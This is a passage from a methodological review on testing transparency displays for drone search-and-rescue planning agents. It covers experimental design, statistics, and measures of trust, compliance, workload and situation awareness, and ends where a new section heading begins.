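Experimenters counterbalance the displays, which means varying their order so that practice and tiredness don't favour one of them. *Argus* (2020), which presents a tool for planning experiments, points out that four conditions have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so using them all equally often requires a multiple of 24 people. A Latin square, in which each condition appears once in every position, requires only a multiple of four.

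The invented test uses this one, with nine operators assigned at random to each row:

| Operators | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 | Mission 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | A | B | D | C |
| 10–18 | B | C | A | D |
| 19–27 | C | D | B | A |
| 28–36 | D | A | C | B |

Each display also directly follows every other display exactly once. In a plain rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), B would directly follow A in three of the four orders, so carryover effects from A would repeatedly help or hurt performance with B.

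The scenarios must also be balanced across the displays. If operators searched the same map four times, they would remember where the hiker was, so each mission needs its own map, missing person and set of mistakes. One mission will inevitably be easier than the others. In the table, everyone gets the four scenarios in the same sequence while the displays rotate, so nine operators use each display in each scenario. The experimenters cannot tell whether people did better in mission 4 because of practice or because of an easier map, but neither gives any display an advantage.

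Rotation cannot correct for a scenario that presents its information differently from the others. Andersson and Othman wanted to know whether people looked at the drone's view more when it conflicted with the ground vehicle's. In the scenarios with fallen logs, a replayed drone picture appeared a few seconds before the vehicle prompted the operator for a decision, but this early replay was missing from the scenario with a parked truck and no conflict. Part of the difference in where people looked therefore came from the timing. Playing through all 16 combinations of display and scenario before the first operator arrives would catch this kind of fault.

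### Students or rescuers, simulator or hillside

Most of these experiments recruited people with little or no experience of the job. Wang's first experiment used 25 students, and more than half of the people Rebensky and colleagues analysed had never flown a drone. Students are easy to recruit in large enough numbers, and experimenters can train them all to the same standard. But they have little knowledge with which to judge the agent's suggestions. An experienced rescuer who knows the area may reject a bad flight whichever display they use, or reject a good one because it goes against habit.

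Other experience matters too. In Andersson and Othman's experiment, people who played video games rated the mental demand about 13.5 percentage points lower than people who did not. If a different group tests each display, a few extra gamers in one group could create a difference that looks like an effect of transparency. Chiou and colleagues compared two control methods in separate groups and balanced experienced participants across the groups.

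A sensible plan is to run the full test with students or new volunteers, then repeat it with a smaller group of rescuers. The second run can show whether rescuers use the reason line unexpectedly or ignore it. Eight rescuers would be too few to show that the effect is the same size as in students.

Simulation makes the four-way comparison possible. Chiou and colleagues chose it because changing light and failing radio links would have given each operator a different mission. On a real hillside, experimenters cannot repeat the same 20 recommendations in the same light and weather for 36 people, and they cannot plan mistakes in a search for someone who is actually missing. A field trial with a volunteer playing the hiker is safe, but wind and daylight will still vary between displays. However, a simulator leaves out cold hands, glare on the screen and the knowledge that a person may die. In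 an online test such as Wang's, operators also use different screens and face distractions the experimenters cannot see, which is a particular problem for measuring workload.

The two settings can be used in sequence. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) describes an online video study of how a robot should prompt passers-by, followed by a small real-world study in which 11 of 13 people opened a door when the robot used both body language and speech, compared with one person in the baseline condition. The video results suggested that detecting a difference between body language alone and speech alone would take 6,902 people, so that comparison was not worth testing in the real world. Search teams could likewise use a simulator to choose which two displays to test in the field.

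### How many operators

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance* (2024), a study of robot autonomy, calculated that it needed 24 participants for 80 percent power. Wang's second experiment needed 36 for 95 percent power. Both calculations assumed a medium effect, f = 0.25, where f is the standard deviation of the condition averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores within a condition. If workload ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points within a condition, an effect of this size could be two displays averaging 7.5 points higher than the other two.

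Such a calculation concerns whether the displays differ at all, but designers usually want to know which ones differ. Four displays give six pairs to compare, and testing each pair at the usual threshold of 0.05 carries a 5 percent risk of a false positive. If the six tests were independent, the risk of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083.

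Rebensky and colleagues found that, compared with the manual condition, operators identified more targets with veto (p = 0.015) and reported lower workload with consent (p = 0.001). If these p-values are uncorrected, only the workload result would pass the stricter threshold.

The correction reduces power. With 36 operators and the spread assumed above, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a workload difference of about 8 points between two displays at 0.0083, compared with about 6.5 points at 0.05. Detecting a 5-point difference at the stricter threshold would take about 90 operators. The experimenters can recover some of this power by planning fewer comparisons. If they care only about what the reason adds (A against B) and what the prediction adds (A against C), they can use 0.025 for each, provided they commit to those two before seeing any data.

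Researchers should also settle the exclusion rules in advance. Rebensky and colleagues removed six participants whose trust ratings or number of hand-taken photographs were at least two standard deviations from the mean. This is risky in a study of trust because it may remove the people who react most strongly to a condition. Excluding people for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a failed training check or a lost connection, and recruiting a replacement for the same row of the table is safer.

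### When workload does not differ significantly

Designers often hope to show that a fuller display requires no extra effort from the operator, but a nonsignificant result is not enough to show this. A p-value above the threshold means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and in a small study they may also be compatible with a large one. Bhaskara's review found that transparency "did not seem to affect" workload in the early experiments, and Andersson and Othman found no significant difference in mental demand between their two levels of autonomy (p = 0.952). Neither finding shows that workload was equal. Lakens (2017) notes that researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect, and recommends an equivalence test instead.

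For an equivalence test, the experimenters first decide the smallest difference that would matter. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains several ways of choosing it. For the invented test, suppose rescue teams would accept up to 5 extra points of workload in return for reasons and predictions. The experimenters then run two one-sided tests of the change in workload from display A to display D, one to reject an increase of 5 points or more and one to reject a decrease of 5 points or more. If both tests reject at the 0.05 level, the experimenters conclude that the difference is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5.

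Suppose mean workload is 2 points higher with D than with A, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The ordinary test gives p = 0.38, which is far from significant. But the 90 percent interval runs from −1.8 to 5.8, so an increase of more than 5 points remains possible. The experimenters have shown neither a difference nor equivalence, so they should report the result as inconclusive. Had the mean difference been 0.5 points, the interval would have run from −3.3 to 4.3, and they could have called the two displays equivalent for their purpose.

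With 36 operators, the interval would fit between the bounds only about 40 percent of the time, even if D and A truly produced the same workload. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 64 operators. The experimenters should also name the one pair they want to show is equivalent, here A and D. If they tested all six pairs and corrected for multiple comparisons, the interval would extend more than 5 points either side of the average, so no result from 36 operators with this spread could demonstrate equivalence.

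## Measuring trust and compliance

Experimenters can count how often operators comply, but trust is an attitude, so they have to ask about it or infer it from other evidence. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found 30 measures in use. The most common was a questionnaire written by each study's own researchers, often with a single question. Results from such questionnaires are hard to compare, so a new experiment should start from an established scale.

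### Trust questionnaires

The most widely cited scale is the Trust in Automation scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". To get a single score, experimenters subtract each distrust rating from 8 and average the results with the trust ratings. An operator who gives every distrust statement a 2 and every trust statement a 5 scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 12, or about 5.4. Answering 12 items takes time, so researchers usually give the scale after a whole mission or block of trials.

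The single score treats distrust as the opposite of trust. When Jian and colleagues asked people how closely various words related to trust and to distrust, the two sets of ratings were strongly negatively correlated. But *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) analysed 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army experiments and found two factors, one for trust and one for distrust. A display that shows uncertainty could make operators both more confident and more wary. If the seven trust ratings rose by 1 point and the five distrust ratings by 1.4, the single score would not change. Experimenters should therefore report the trust and distrust scores separately as well as the single score.

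The statement "I am familiar with the system" fits poorly with the other items. Its correlation with their total was only 0.33 to 0.39 in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025). Familiarity also grows with practice, so if each operator flies four missions, scores on this item would tend to rise from one mission to the next regardless of the display.

Other researchers use far fewer questions. Muir and Moray (1996) asked for one trust rating out of 100 and another of how sure people were of that rating. Lee and Moray (1992), building on Muir's earlier work, used one question each on predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust. In 1994 they measured both trust in the automation and self-confidence in doing the task by hand, on the theory that people hand over a task when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. Measuring both would be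 useful in a search experiment. A rescuer who knows the hillside might rate the flight planner at 70 and their own route-planning at 85, and so reject a flight that a student with the same trust in the planner but less self-confidence would accept.

On Schaefer's scale (2016), people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in particular ways, and the average is the trust score. The full version has 40 items, but a 14-item version is better suited to software without a body. Schaefer designed the scale for use before and after people work with the robot, so the change in score reflects what they learned from the experience.

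*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that trust scales can measure two different things, so these scales are not interchangeable. If one study finds that reasons raise trust and another finds that they do not, the difference may come from their questionnaires.

### Trust items that measure transparency

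Several trust questionnaires include questions about understanding. Madsen and Gregor's scale has 25 items, five of them on how understandable the system seems. Newer scales by Körber and colleagues and by Wojton and colleagues also count understanding towards trust. This is reasonable for describing an operator's overall opinion of a system, but it causes problems in an experiment on transparency.

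Suppose display B, which adds the planner's reason, raises each of Madsen and Gregor's five understanding items by 2 points and changes nothing else. The average over all 25 items rises by 0.4, and the experimenters report that transparency increased trust, even though they found only that people who saw a reason said they understood the planner better.

Jian's scale has a milder version of the problem. An operator can rate "The system is reliable" by repeating a reliability figure from the display. Experimenters should decide before the study which items measure trust, and report the understanding items separately as perceived transparency. They should also keep the word "trust" out of the transparency questions, because an item such as "The planner gives reasons I can trust" would make the two scores rise together regardless of what the display showed.

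### Ratings during the mission

A questionnaire at the end of a mission cannot show how trust changed during it. One operator's trust in the planner may stay at 70 out of 100 throughout. Another's may start at 90, drop to 30 after two bad flights in a row and climb back to 70. Both give the same final rating, although the second operator may have rejected several good flights while their trust was low. People also misremember how they felt earlier, and *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) adds that they may give the answer that seems socially desirable.

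Operators give momentary trust ratings straight after each interaction, so the ratings do not depend on later recall and researchers can plot trust over successive trials. Some researchers ask only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) piloted a similar running measure in a search-and-rescue experiment. Twenty-eight people, five of whom had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators, used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors in Houston and bring them supplies. Software recommended flight paths, alternating between good and poor recommendations in three-minute blocks. The poor ones could send a drone through smoke or out of the search area. The experiment did not vary transparency.

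Participants rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 5, using separate keys to raise, lower and confirm the rating. They could do this whenever their trust changed, and a prompt flashed 30 seconds after each report. In the first three minutes of a mission, trust averaged 2.98 with good recommendations and 2.66 with poor ones. The difference was statistically significant but small for such a large change in quality, perhaps because only 15 participants noticed that the quality varied.

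The ratings also matched behaviour to some extent, since people who reported higher trust were more likely to accept recommendations without reading them. However, participants often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them aloud, and Hartzler and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have added to workload. A two-minute-old rating may also be out of date.

In the invented test, the operator makes 20 decisions per mission and can give a trust rating after each one. The operator should give the rating after choosing a flight but before learning how it turned out. Asking earlier might prompt the operator to look harder at the recommendation, and asking later could let a lucky find raise the rating of a bad flight. "I can trust the system" would be a good question to adapt, because it correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 with the rest of Jian's scale in McGrath and colleagues' data.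 The experimenters can still give the full scale after each mission.

### Do the scales detect changes in trust?

*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that scales written for human teams or simple automation may miss what is specific to working with autonomous agents. Other work from 2025 suggests that the scales detect large differences in how trustworthy an agent appears, but may not predict well what operators will do.

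McGrath and colleagues had people read short stories about AI systems that had served them well or badly. In one, a virtual assistant had recommended either a good phone plan or one with poor reception. The average score on Jian's scale was 5.05 after the good story and 3.45 after the bad one. The averages were further apart, at 5.22 and 2.66, on a three-item version that measured whether people were confident in the assistant, found it reliable and could trust it. The short version is therefore a sensible choice when a mission has natural pauses. But the stories differed far more than two displays for the same flight planner would, and nobody in these studies had to act on a recommendation.

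In a simulator study by Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, 17 Army aviators handled four tasks at once, with automation available for each. They completed Jian's trust scale after every five-minute trial. Their trust scores did not significantly predict how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on themselves, or how often they did so when a prompt suggested it. Workload did predict whether they followed prompts, with an average rating of 20.8 when they did and 15.9 when they did not.

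With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and behaviour. The workload result also points to a risk in relying on acceptance counts alone. If a wordy display makes operators busier, they may accept more recommendations because they have no time to question them.

### Acceptance, checking and override

The basic behavioural measure is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that the operator follows. Its value depends on knowing which recommendations were right, because there are four possible outcomes:

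- **Correct acceptance:** the operator follows a right recommendation.
- **Wrong acceptance:** the operator follows a wrong one.
- **Correct rejection:** the operator turns down a wrong one.
- **Wrong rejection:** the operator turns down a right one.

Many studies report only the overall acceptance rate. In an experiment on drone swarms, Hussein and colleagues also counted correct rejections. A search map has no accept button, so Wang's experiments use a compliance index based on the map.

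Verification means checking a recommendation before deciding. Researchers usually treat it as a sign of limited trust, but it is only a useful measure if checking takes time or effort. In Hartzler's study, participants opened and read 81 percent of the 841 sets of recommendations. They answered 119 sets without reading them, rejecting 96 and accepting 23. The researchers think workload was low enough for people to check nearly everything. In the invented test, radio messages compete for the operator's time, and the software could log when an operator opens the terrain map before deciding.

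An override happens when the operator takes control from an agent that is already acting, for example by turning a drone back halfway along its route. Overrides are only possible with agents that act without asking first, so the invented test has none. Few overrides can mean that the operator had high trust in the agent or was too busy to notice a mistake.

Software details can also change these counts. When a participant in Hartzler's study accepted a path, the drone first flew back to where it had been when the recommendation appeared, so a good recommendation became less worth accepting the longer the participant took to read it. A low acceptance rate in that study might partly reflect this design.

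### High compliance, worse decisions

Suppose an operator in the hypothetical test receives 15 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones with each display. Display A shows only the recommended flight, and the operator accepts 14 of the right recommendations and 4 of the wrong ones. Display B also shows the reason for the recommendation, and the operator accepts 13 of the right ones and 1 of the wrong ones.

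| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Compliance | 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct decisions | 15 of 20 (75%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.66 | 1.95 |

Giving the agent's reason led the operator to miss one good flight and avoid three bad ones, which improved the operator's decisions but lowered compliance. The agent is right 75 percent of the time, so an operator who always decided correctly would comply 75 percent of the time. But an operator who accepted 11 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones out of 20 would have the same compliance rate, with only 12 correct decisions.

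The last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how good it is. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The operator accepts any recommendation whose impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

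d′ = z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. For display A, the shares are 0.933 and 0.80, which gives 1.50 − 0.84 = 0.66. For display B, they are 0.867 and 0.20, which gives 1.11 − (−0.84) = 1.95. An operator who could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones would score 0, however many they accepted.

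From the same figures, the operator's threshold for approval with display A is 1.17 standard deviations below the midpoint between the two averages, so the operator approves even flights that make a poor impression. With display B, it is only 0.13 standard deviations below. Showing the reason made the operator better at telling the flights apart and also less ready to approve them. A display that only made people more suspicious would raise the threshold without increasing d′.

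Unlike the percentage of correct decisions, sensitivity (d′) does not depend directly on how often the agent is right. If the agent were right 95 percent of the time and the operator still accepted the same shares of right and wrong recommendations, display A would produce about 90 percent correct decisions and display B about 86 percent. The two displays would be level at 90 percent reliability. An operator who rubber-stamps recommendations therefore makes fewer mistakes when the agent is very reliable. Display B would still be the better choice at 95 percent reliability if approving a bad flight did more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a good one. Experimenters should report d′ alongside the raw counts so that search teams can apply their own agent's reliability and their own estimates of the harm from each kind of error.

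Five wrong recommendations are too few to give a dependable score for one person. If the operator had accepted two of them with display B instead of one, d′ would have dropped from 1.95 to 1.36. If they had accepted none, d′ would have been infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total, but an operator who approved everything would then score 0.48 instead of 0, because there are more right recommendations than wrong ones. A better approach is to analyse the decisions of all 36 operators together with a multilevel probit regression, a statistical model that allows for differences between people. This gives 540 decisions on right recommendations and 180 on wrong ones for each display.

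### Higher trust and better trust

Trust ratings should also be reported separately for right and wrong recommendations. Suppose operators using display A give an average momentary trust rating of 80 out of 100 when the planner is right and 78 when it is wrong. With display B, the ratings are 75 and 45. The overall average is 79.5 for A and 67.5 for B, so a reader who saw only the averages would correctly conclude that reasons reduce trust. But trust is much better calibrated with display B, because it drops when the planner makes a mistake.

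A study that gives only an end-of-mission questionnaire can compare trust between missions in which the agent was more and less reliable, but not between individual recommendations. A higher average trust rating is an improvement only if operators previously trusted the agent too little. Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between trust ratings and mission performance, which is another reason not to assume that higher ratings are better.

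### Inferring trust from brain signals and gaze

Operators cannot keep answering questions during a real search, so some researchers are trying to infer trust from brain activity. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses infrared light sensors in a cap to track blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

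Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, had 19 pairs of students work with a scripted agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. Sometimes the agent explained its placements and stated how certain it was. Without this information, students reported less trust, but they accepted only about 0.3 fewer placements out of 12, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.092). Acceptance may have been an insensitive measure because both students had to agree on each decision.

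Activity in a region at the side of the frontal lobe was also higher when the agent withheld explanations. Other studies link this region to both mental effort and suspicion, so the signal cannot show which the students were experiencing. Results for the agent's reliability were weaker still. Blood oxygen differed between the more and less reliable agents in only one of 42 measurement channels, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about two.

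The researchers then looked at the 15 seconds before a student moved one of the agent's placements. A brain region associated with judging other people's intentions was more active than when students let a placement stand, but the difference was significant only when the agent gave explanations or was mostly reliable. With the less reliable agent, the difference appeared in another region and in the opposite direction. A monitoring system would therefore need information about the agent's behavior to interpret the signal. Students about to move a placement were presumably also thinking about where to put it, and the comparison cannot separate this planning from distrust.

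The EEG evidence is newer but comes from only ten students. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025), each student watched a simulated robot arm place cubes on a rack and moved a slider whenever their trust changed. The arm's accuracy switched between 90 and 30 percent. The researchers built models for each student to predict the slider position from the EEG. For all ten students, models that used the coordination between frontal and central brain regions had smaller errors than models that used signal strength alone, though for some students the difference was only a few percent.

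The researchers tested each model on moments picked at random from the same hour-long session as its training data. The results therefore do not show that a model would work the next day or for another person, or that any brain signal indicates trust in people generally. A model trained on a slider also cannot measure trust better than the slider itself. Students moved the slider between 66 and 281 times, and predictions were generally worst for those who made the largest and fastest changes.

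Kohn and colleagues recommend brain measures mainly for research on how trust works, and consider eye tracking the best-established physiological measure. People who trust an automated system less tend to look at it more often. In a transparency experiment, however, operators may look at the planner's panel for longer because display B has an extra line to read, rather than because they distrust the planner.

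## Measuring workload, situation awareness and mission performance

Extra information on a display can help an operator catch a bad flight plan, but reading it takes time and effort. A display can therefore improve workload, situation awareness or performance while making another of the three worse. For this reason, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) considers all three together in its review of 17 transparency experiments.

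### The NASA Task Load Index

Researchers most often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, describe its origins in 16 experiments on 10 possible factors. The final version has six scales, which operators mark from 0 to 100 after a task:

- **Mental demand:** how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took.
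- **Physical demand:** how much physical activity it took.
- **Temporal demand:** how much time pressure the operator felt.
- **Performance:** how successful the operator thinks they were.
- **Effort:** how hard the operator had to work to do that well.
- **Frustration:** how irritated, stressed or discouraged the operator felt.

The NASA-TLX performance scale runs from "good" to "poor", so a high number means poor performance. NASA warns in the manual that this order has confused some people. The rating is also only the operator's opinion, so someone who approved five bad flights without noticing may mark "good", which lowers their workload score.

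There are two ways to get an overall score. The raw score is the plain average of the six ratings. For the original, weighted score, the operator also looks at all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. One operator's answers might look like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
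|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Effort | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Frustration | 35 | 2 | 70 |
| Total | 280 | 15 | 865 |

The raw score is 280 / 6 = 46.7 and the weighted score is 865 / 15 = 57.7. The weighted score is higher because this operator gave the most weight to the scales they rated highest. A reader comparing a raw score from one study with a weighted score from another could mistake this 11-point gap for an effect of the display.

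*Synthetic TLX* (2026) describes raw scoring as common practice, but the evidence does not clearly favour raw or weighted scoring. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, counted 29 studies that compared the two, and the raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, object that the weights are arbitrary. Anyone who answers the 15 pairwise comparisons consistently produces the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so their top scale always gets a third of the total weight and their bottom scale gets none.

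Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, defend the weights because they show which kinds of load matter to each person. In their small online study, the seven people who completed the full procedure averaged 65.29 on the weighted score and 51.81 on the raw score. They took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for people who only gave ratings, and found the questionnaire more frustrating. In a transparency test with four missions, participants would need to give weights only once, so the extra time matters less than the added complication. The raw score is a reasonable default, provided the experimenters choose it before they see the data.

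They should report the six scales as well. Suppose the ratings in the table came from display A, which shows only the recommended flight. With display B, which adds the reason, the same operator gives 85, 20, 65, 30, 60 and 20. The raw score is again 46.7, while the weighted score rises from 57.7 to 62.3. Neither total shows that the operator found the decisions harder but felt more successful and much less frustrated. A designer who knew this might shorten the reason rather than remove it. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo note that testing scales separately requires a stricter significance threshold, so it is best to test the overall score and use the six scales to interpret it.

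Nobody has established a score at which workload becomes too high. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and another in which two groups who only had to wait scored 12.0 and 14.8. They also cite evidence that ratings do not rise evenly with workload, so a 10-point increase near the middle of the scale may not mean the same as one near the top. The index is therefore more useful for comparing two displays in the same test than for deciding whether either one is safe.

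### Spare capacity, eye movements and response time

An operator who is idle for 15 minutes and overwhelmed for two may rate the mission's workload as moderate. Shorter scales can detect such peaks because operators can answer them during the mission.

Test pilots helped to develop the Bedford scale at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment. Its ten points measure spare capacity, the attention a pilot has left for other tasks. *Inflight Assessment of Workload Using Pilot Ratings and Heart Rate* (Roscoe, 1987) gives the decision tree for choosing a rating. A pilot who could not complete the task gives a 10. Otherwise, the rating is 7 to 9 if the workload was intolerable, 4 to 6 if it was tolerable but the pilot would have wanted less, and 1 to 3 if it was satisfactory. A 3 means the pilot could have handled every additional task they wanted to, and a 7 means they had very little capacity left.

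Roscoe warns that the scale's steps are not equal and that comparisons between pilots are not valid. Having each operator use every display largely avoids the second problem. He also found the method less valuable for pilots who were only monitoring, which is a more serious limitation for drone searches because drone operators mostly monitor. The scale also ignores how long the strain lasts. *Beyond Bedford; Development of a Two-Dimensional Pilot Workload Rating Scale* (Ridgway, Shattock and Hare, 2018) proposed a scale that adds the duration of the greatest effort.

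A secondary task measures operators' spare capacity without relying on their own ratings. If operators in the hypothetical test answer 90 percent of radio messages within ten seconds with display A and 75 percent with display D, which adds the reason and the predicted outcome, then display D probably leaves them less spare attention. The radio task can reveal added workload that the flight decisions do not, because people often work harder to maintain their performance on the main task. OGHFA, a guide to human factors in aviation, notes that the added task has to be demanding enough to use up the spare capacity, but may then interfere with the main one. Experimenters should tell every operator which task takes priority, because otherwise some will answer the radio promptly and neglect the flights.

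Eye trackers record where operators look and how wide their pupils are. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and van de Merwe and colleagues mention an earlier review in which the sign of increased workload came from pupil diameter in a single study. But pupils also narrow in bright light, so adding a white panel to a display could make the same work look easier. Gaze direction is easier to interpret. If half of the operators never look at the reason line, the lack of an effect does not show that reasons are useless.

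Response time, measured from when a recommendation appears to when the operator decides, is easy to record. But an operator may take 20 seconds because they are reading the reason for the recommendation, checking the map or dealing with the radio. Researchers can use response time to find out whether a display slows operators down, and eye-tracking data and the radio log to help work out why.

### Testing awareness and asking about it

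The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, tests what operators know. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, hides the screen and asks questions about the mission. In a drone search, a perception question might be "Which segments have a drone over them?", a comprehension question might be "Why has Drone 2 stopped?", and a projection question might be "Which segment will the drones finish next?" The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's log.

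When an answer is a list, experimenters can score it by dividing the number of correct items by the number of different items that appear in the answer, the log or both. If drones are over Segments 3, 7 and 9 and the operator names 3, 7 and 8, two of the four different segments (3, 7, 8 and 9) are correct answers, for a score of 0.5. Naming all ten segments on a map would score only 0.3, so operators do not benefit from guessing widely.

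Operators must be able to answer the situation awareness questions with any of the displays. "What chance of success did the planner predict?" is unsuitable because only some displays, such as D, show the figure. A higher score for D than for A, which omits it, would only show that operators can read the figure on the screen. "Which slope has the drone not yet covered?" is a better question because every display gives operators the information to answer it.

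The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on the operator's own judgement. Its short version has three ratings from 1 to 7: the demand on the operator's attention, the supply of attention they had available, and their understanding of the situation. The score is

SART = supply + understanding − demand

and can range from −5 to 13.

SAGAT and SART can disagree for several reasons. An operator who has not noticed that Drone 2 stopped may feel fully informed, which gives a high SART score and a low SAGAT score. Another may rely on the screen for battery levels instead of memorizing them, and fail a SAGAT question that one glance would have answered. SART also subtracts demand from the awareness score. If supply stays at 5 and understanding at 6 while demand rises from 3 to 6, the score falls from 8 to 5, although the operator understands the mission as well as before. A drop in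 SART can therefore reflect the same increase in workload that a workload questionnaire has already measured.

### Six pilots with 5, 10 and 15 drones

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used most of these measures in one experiment on *FleetScape*, a headset display that shows the drones above a miniature three-dimensional model of the area. Six experienced pilots used it to supervise simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones. They had seven minutes to cover as many of 532 inspection points as they could while dealing with collision warnings and lost GPS signals. The researchers froze each mission three times for SAGAT questions, and the pilots gave Bedford and SART ratings at the end. The experiment varied fleet size but not the transparency of the display.

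| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedford workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| SART (−5 to 13) | 7.67 | 6.1 | 4.83 |
| SAGAT, drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| SAGAT, mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Workload rose with each increase in fleet size, while the pilots' knowledge of the drones' status fell mostly between 5 and 10 drones. From 10 to 15 drones, the pilots' self-rated situation awareness (SART) kept falling, but their SAGAT score for drone status hardly changed. The pilots may have felt less aware mainly because they were busier.

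Perception of mission progress rose from 0.65 with 5 drones to 0.80 with 15, while comprehension fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so the average obscures two opposite changes. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise in perception to a live three-dimensional scan that showed where drones were working. The question may also have become easier, because it concerned which of five buildings had active drones, and with 15 drones in the air, "all of them" would often be nearly right. The projection scores also need caution. The researchers marked each answer by whether it fitted the pilot's stated reason, so a sensible forecast could earn the point even if it turned out wrong.

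Points covered per drone dropped partly because the drones shared a fixed total of 532 points. If every point counts once, 15 drones can average no more than 35.5 each, which is below the 38.2 that pilots achieved with 10. Total coverage rose from about 198 points with 5 drones to 382 with 10 and 482 with 15, although pilots with 15 drones knew the least about what each drone was doing.

Xu and colleagues also estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can look after. Each drone needed about 25 seconds of attention every 263 seconds or so, which gives a fan-out of 10.6 when calculated from the unrounded figures. They treat this as an upper limit and consider 5 to 10 drones more realistic, because real flights involve delays and faults that the simulator left out. Even that range is tentative because the study had only six pilots, and the researchers say they have not yet tested the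 display in search and rescue.

### Keeping the fleet and the controls the same

Workload also depends on how many drones the operator was watching just before. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones changed between clips by 2 for 16 participants and by 4 to 16 for the other 18.

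Compared with when the swarm's size had not changed, people generally rated their workload the same or higher after a small decrease and the same or lower after a small increase. Hunt and colleagues conclude that workload persists after a swarm shrinks and that gradual growth helps operators adjust. The same pattern would appear if people simply kept each rating close to their last one. The effect disappeared when the size changed by eight or more, but people were then less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

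Seven-second clips are very different from a rescue mission, but the results are still relevant to the order in which missions are flown. In the FleetScape study, pilots flew 10 drones either first or straight after 5, never after 15. Any effect of the previous fleet on their ratings would therefore have differed across the three fleet sizes.

The control method can matter as much as the number of drones. In the maritime search by Bjurling and colleagues, which always used 20 drones, assigning areas instead of routes lowered operators' workload and let them cover more area with far fewer commands. They also rated their situation awareness higher. The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* describes military field exercises in which a trained commander directed the robots by choosing preset "plays" and making small adjustments. A limit of about ten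 drones therefore applies to a particular way of controlling them.

A transparency test should use the same number of drones and the same controls with every display. If a drone has to leave for a battery change, it should leave at the same point in each mission. Otherwise, a display could appear to raise workload only because more drones left during its missions.

### What counts as a good search

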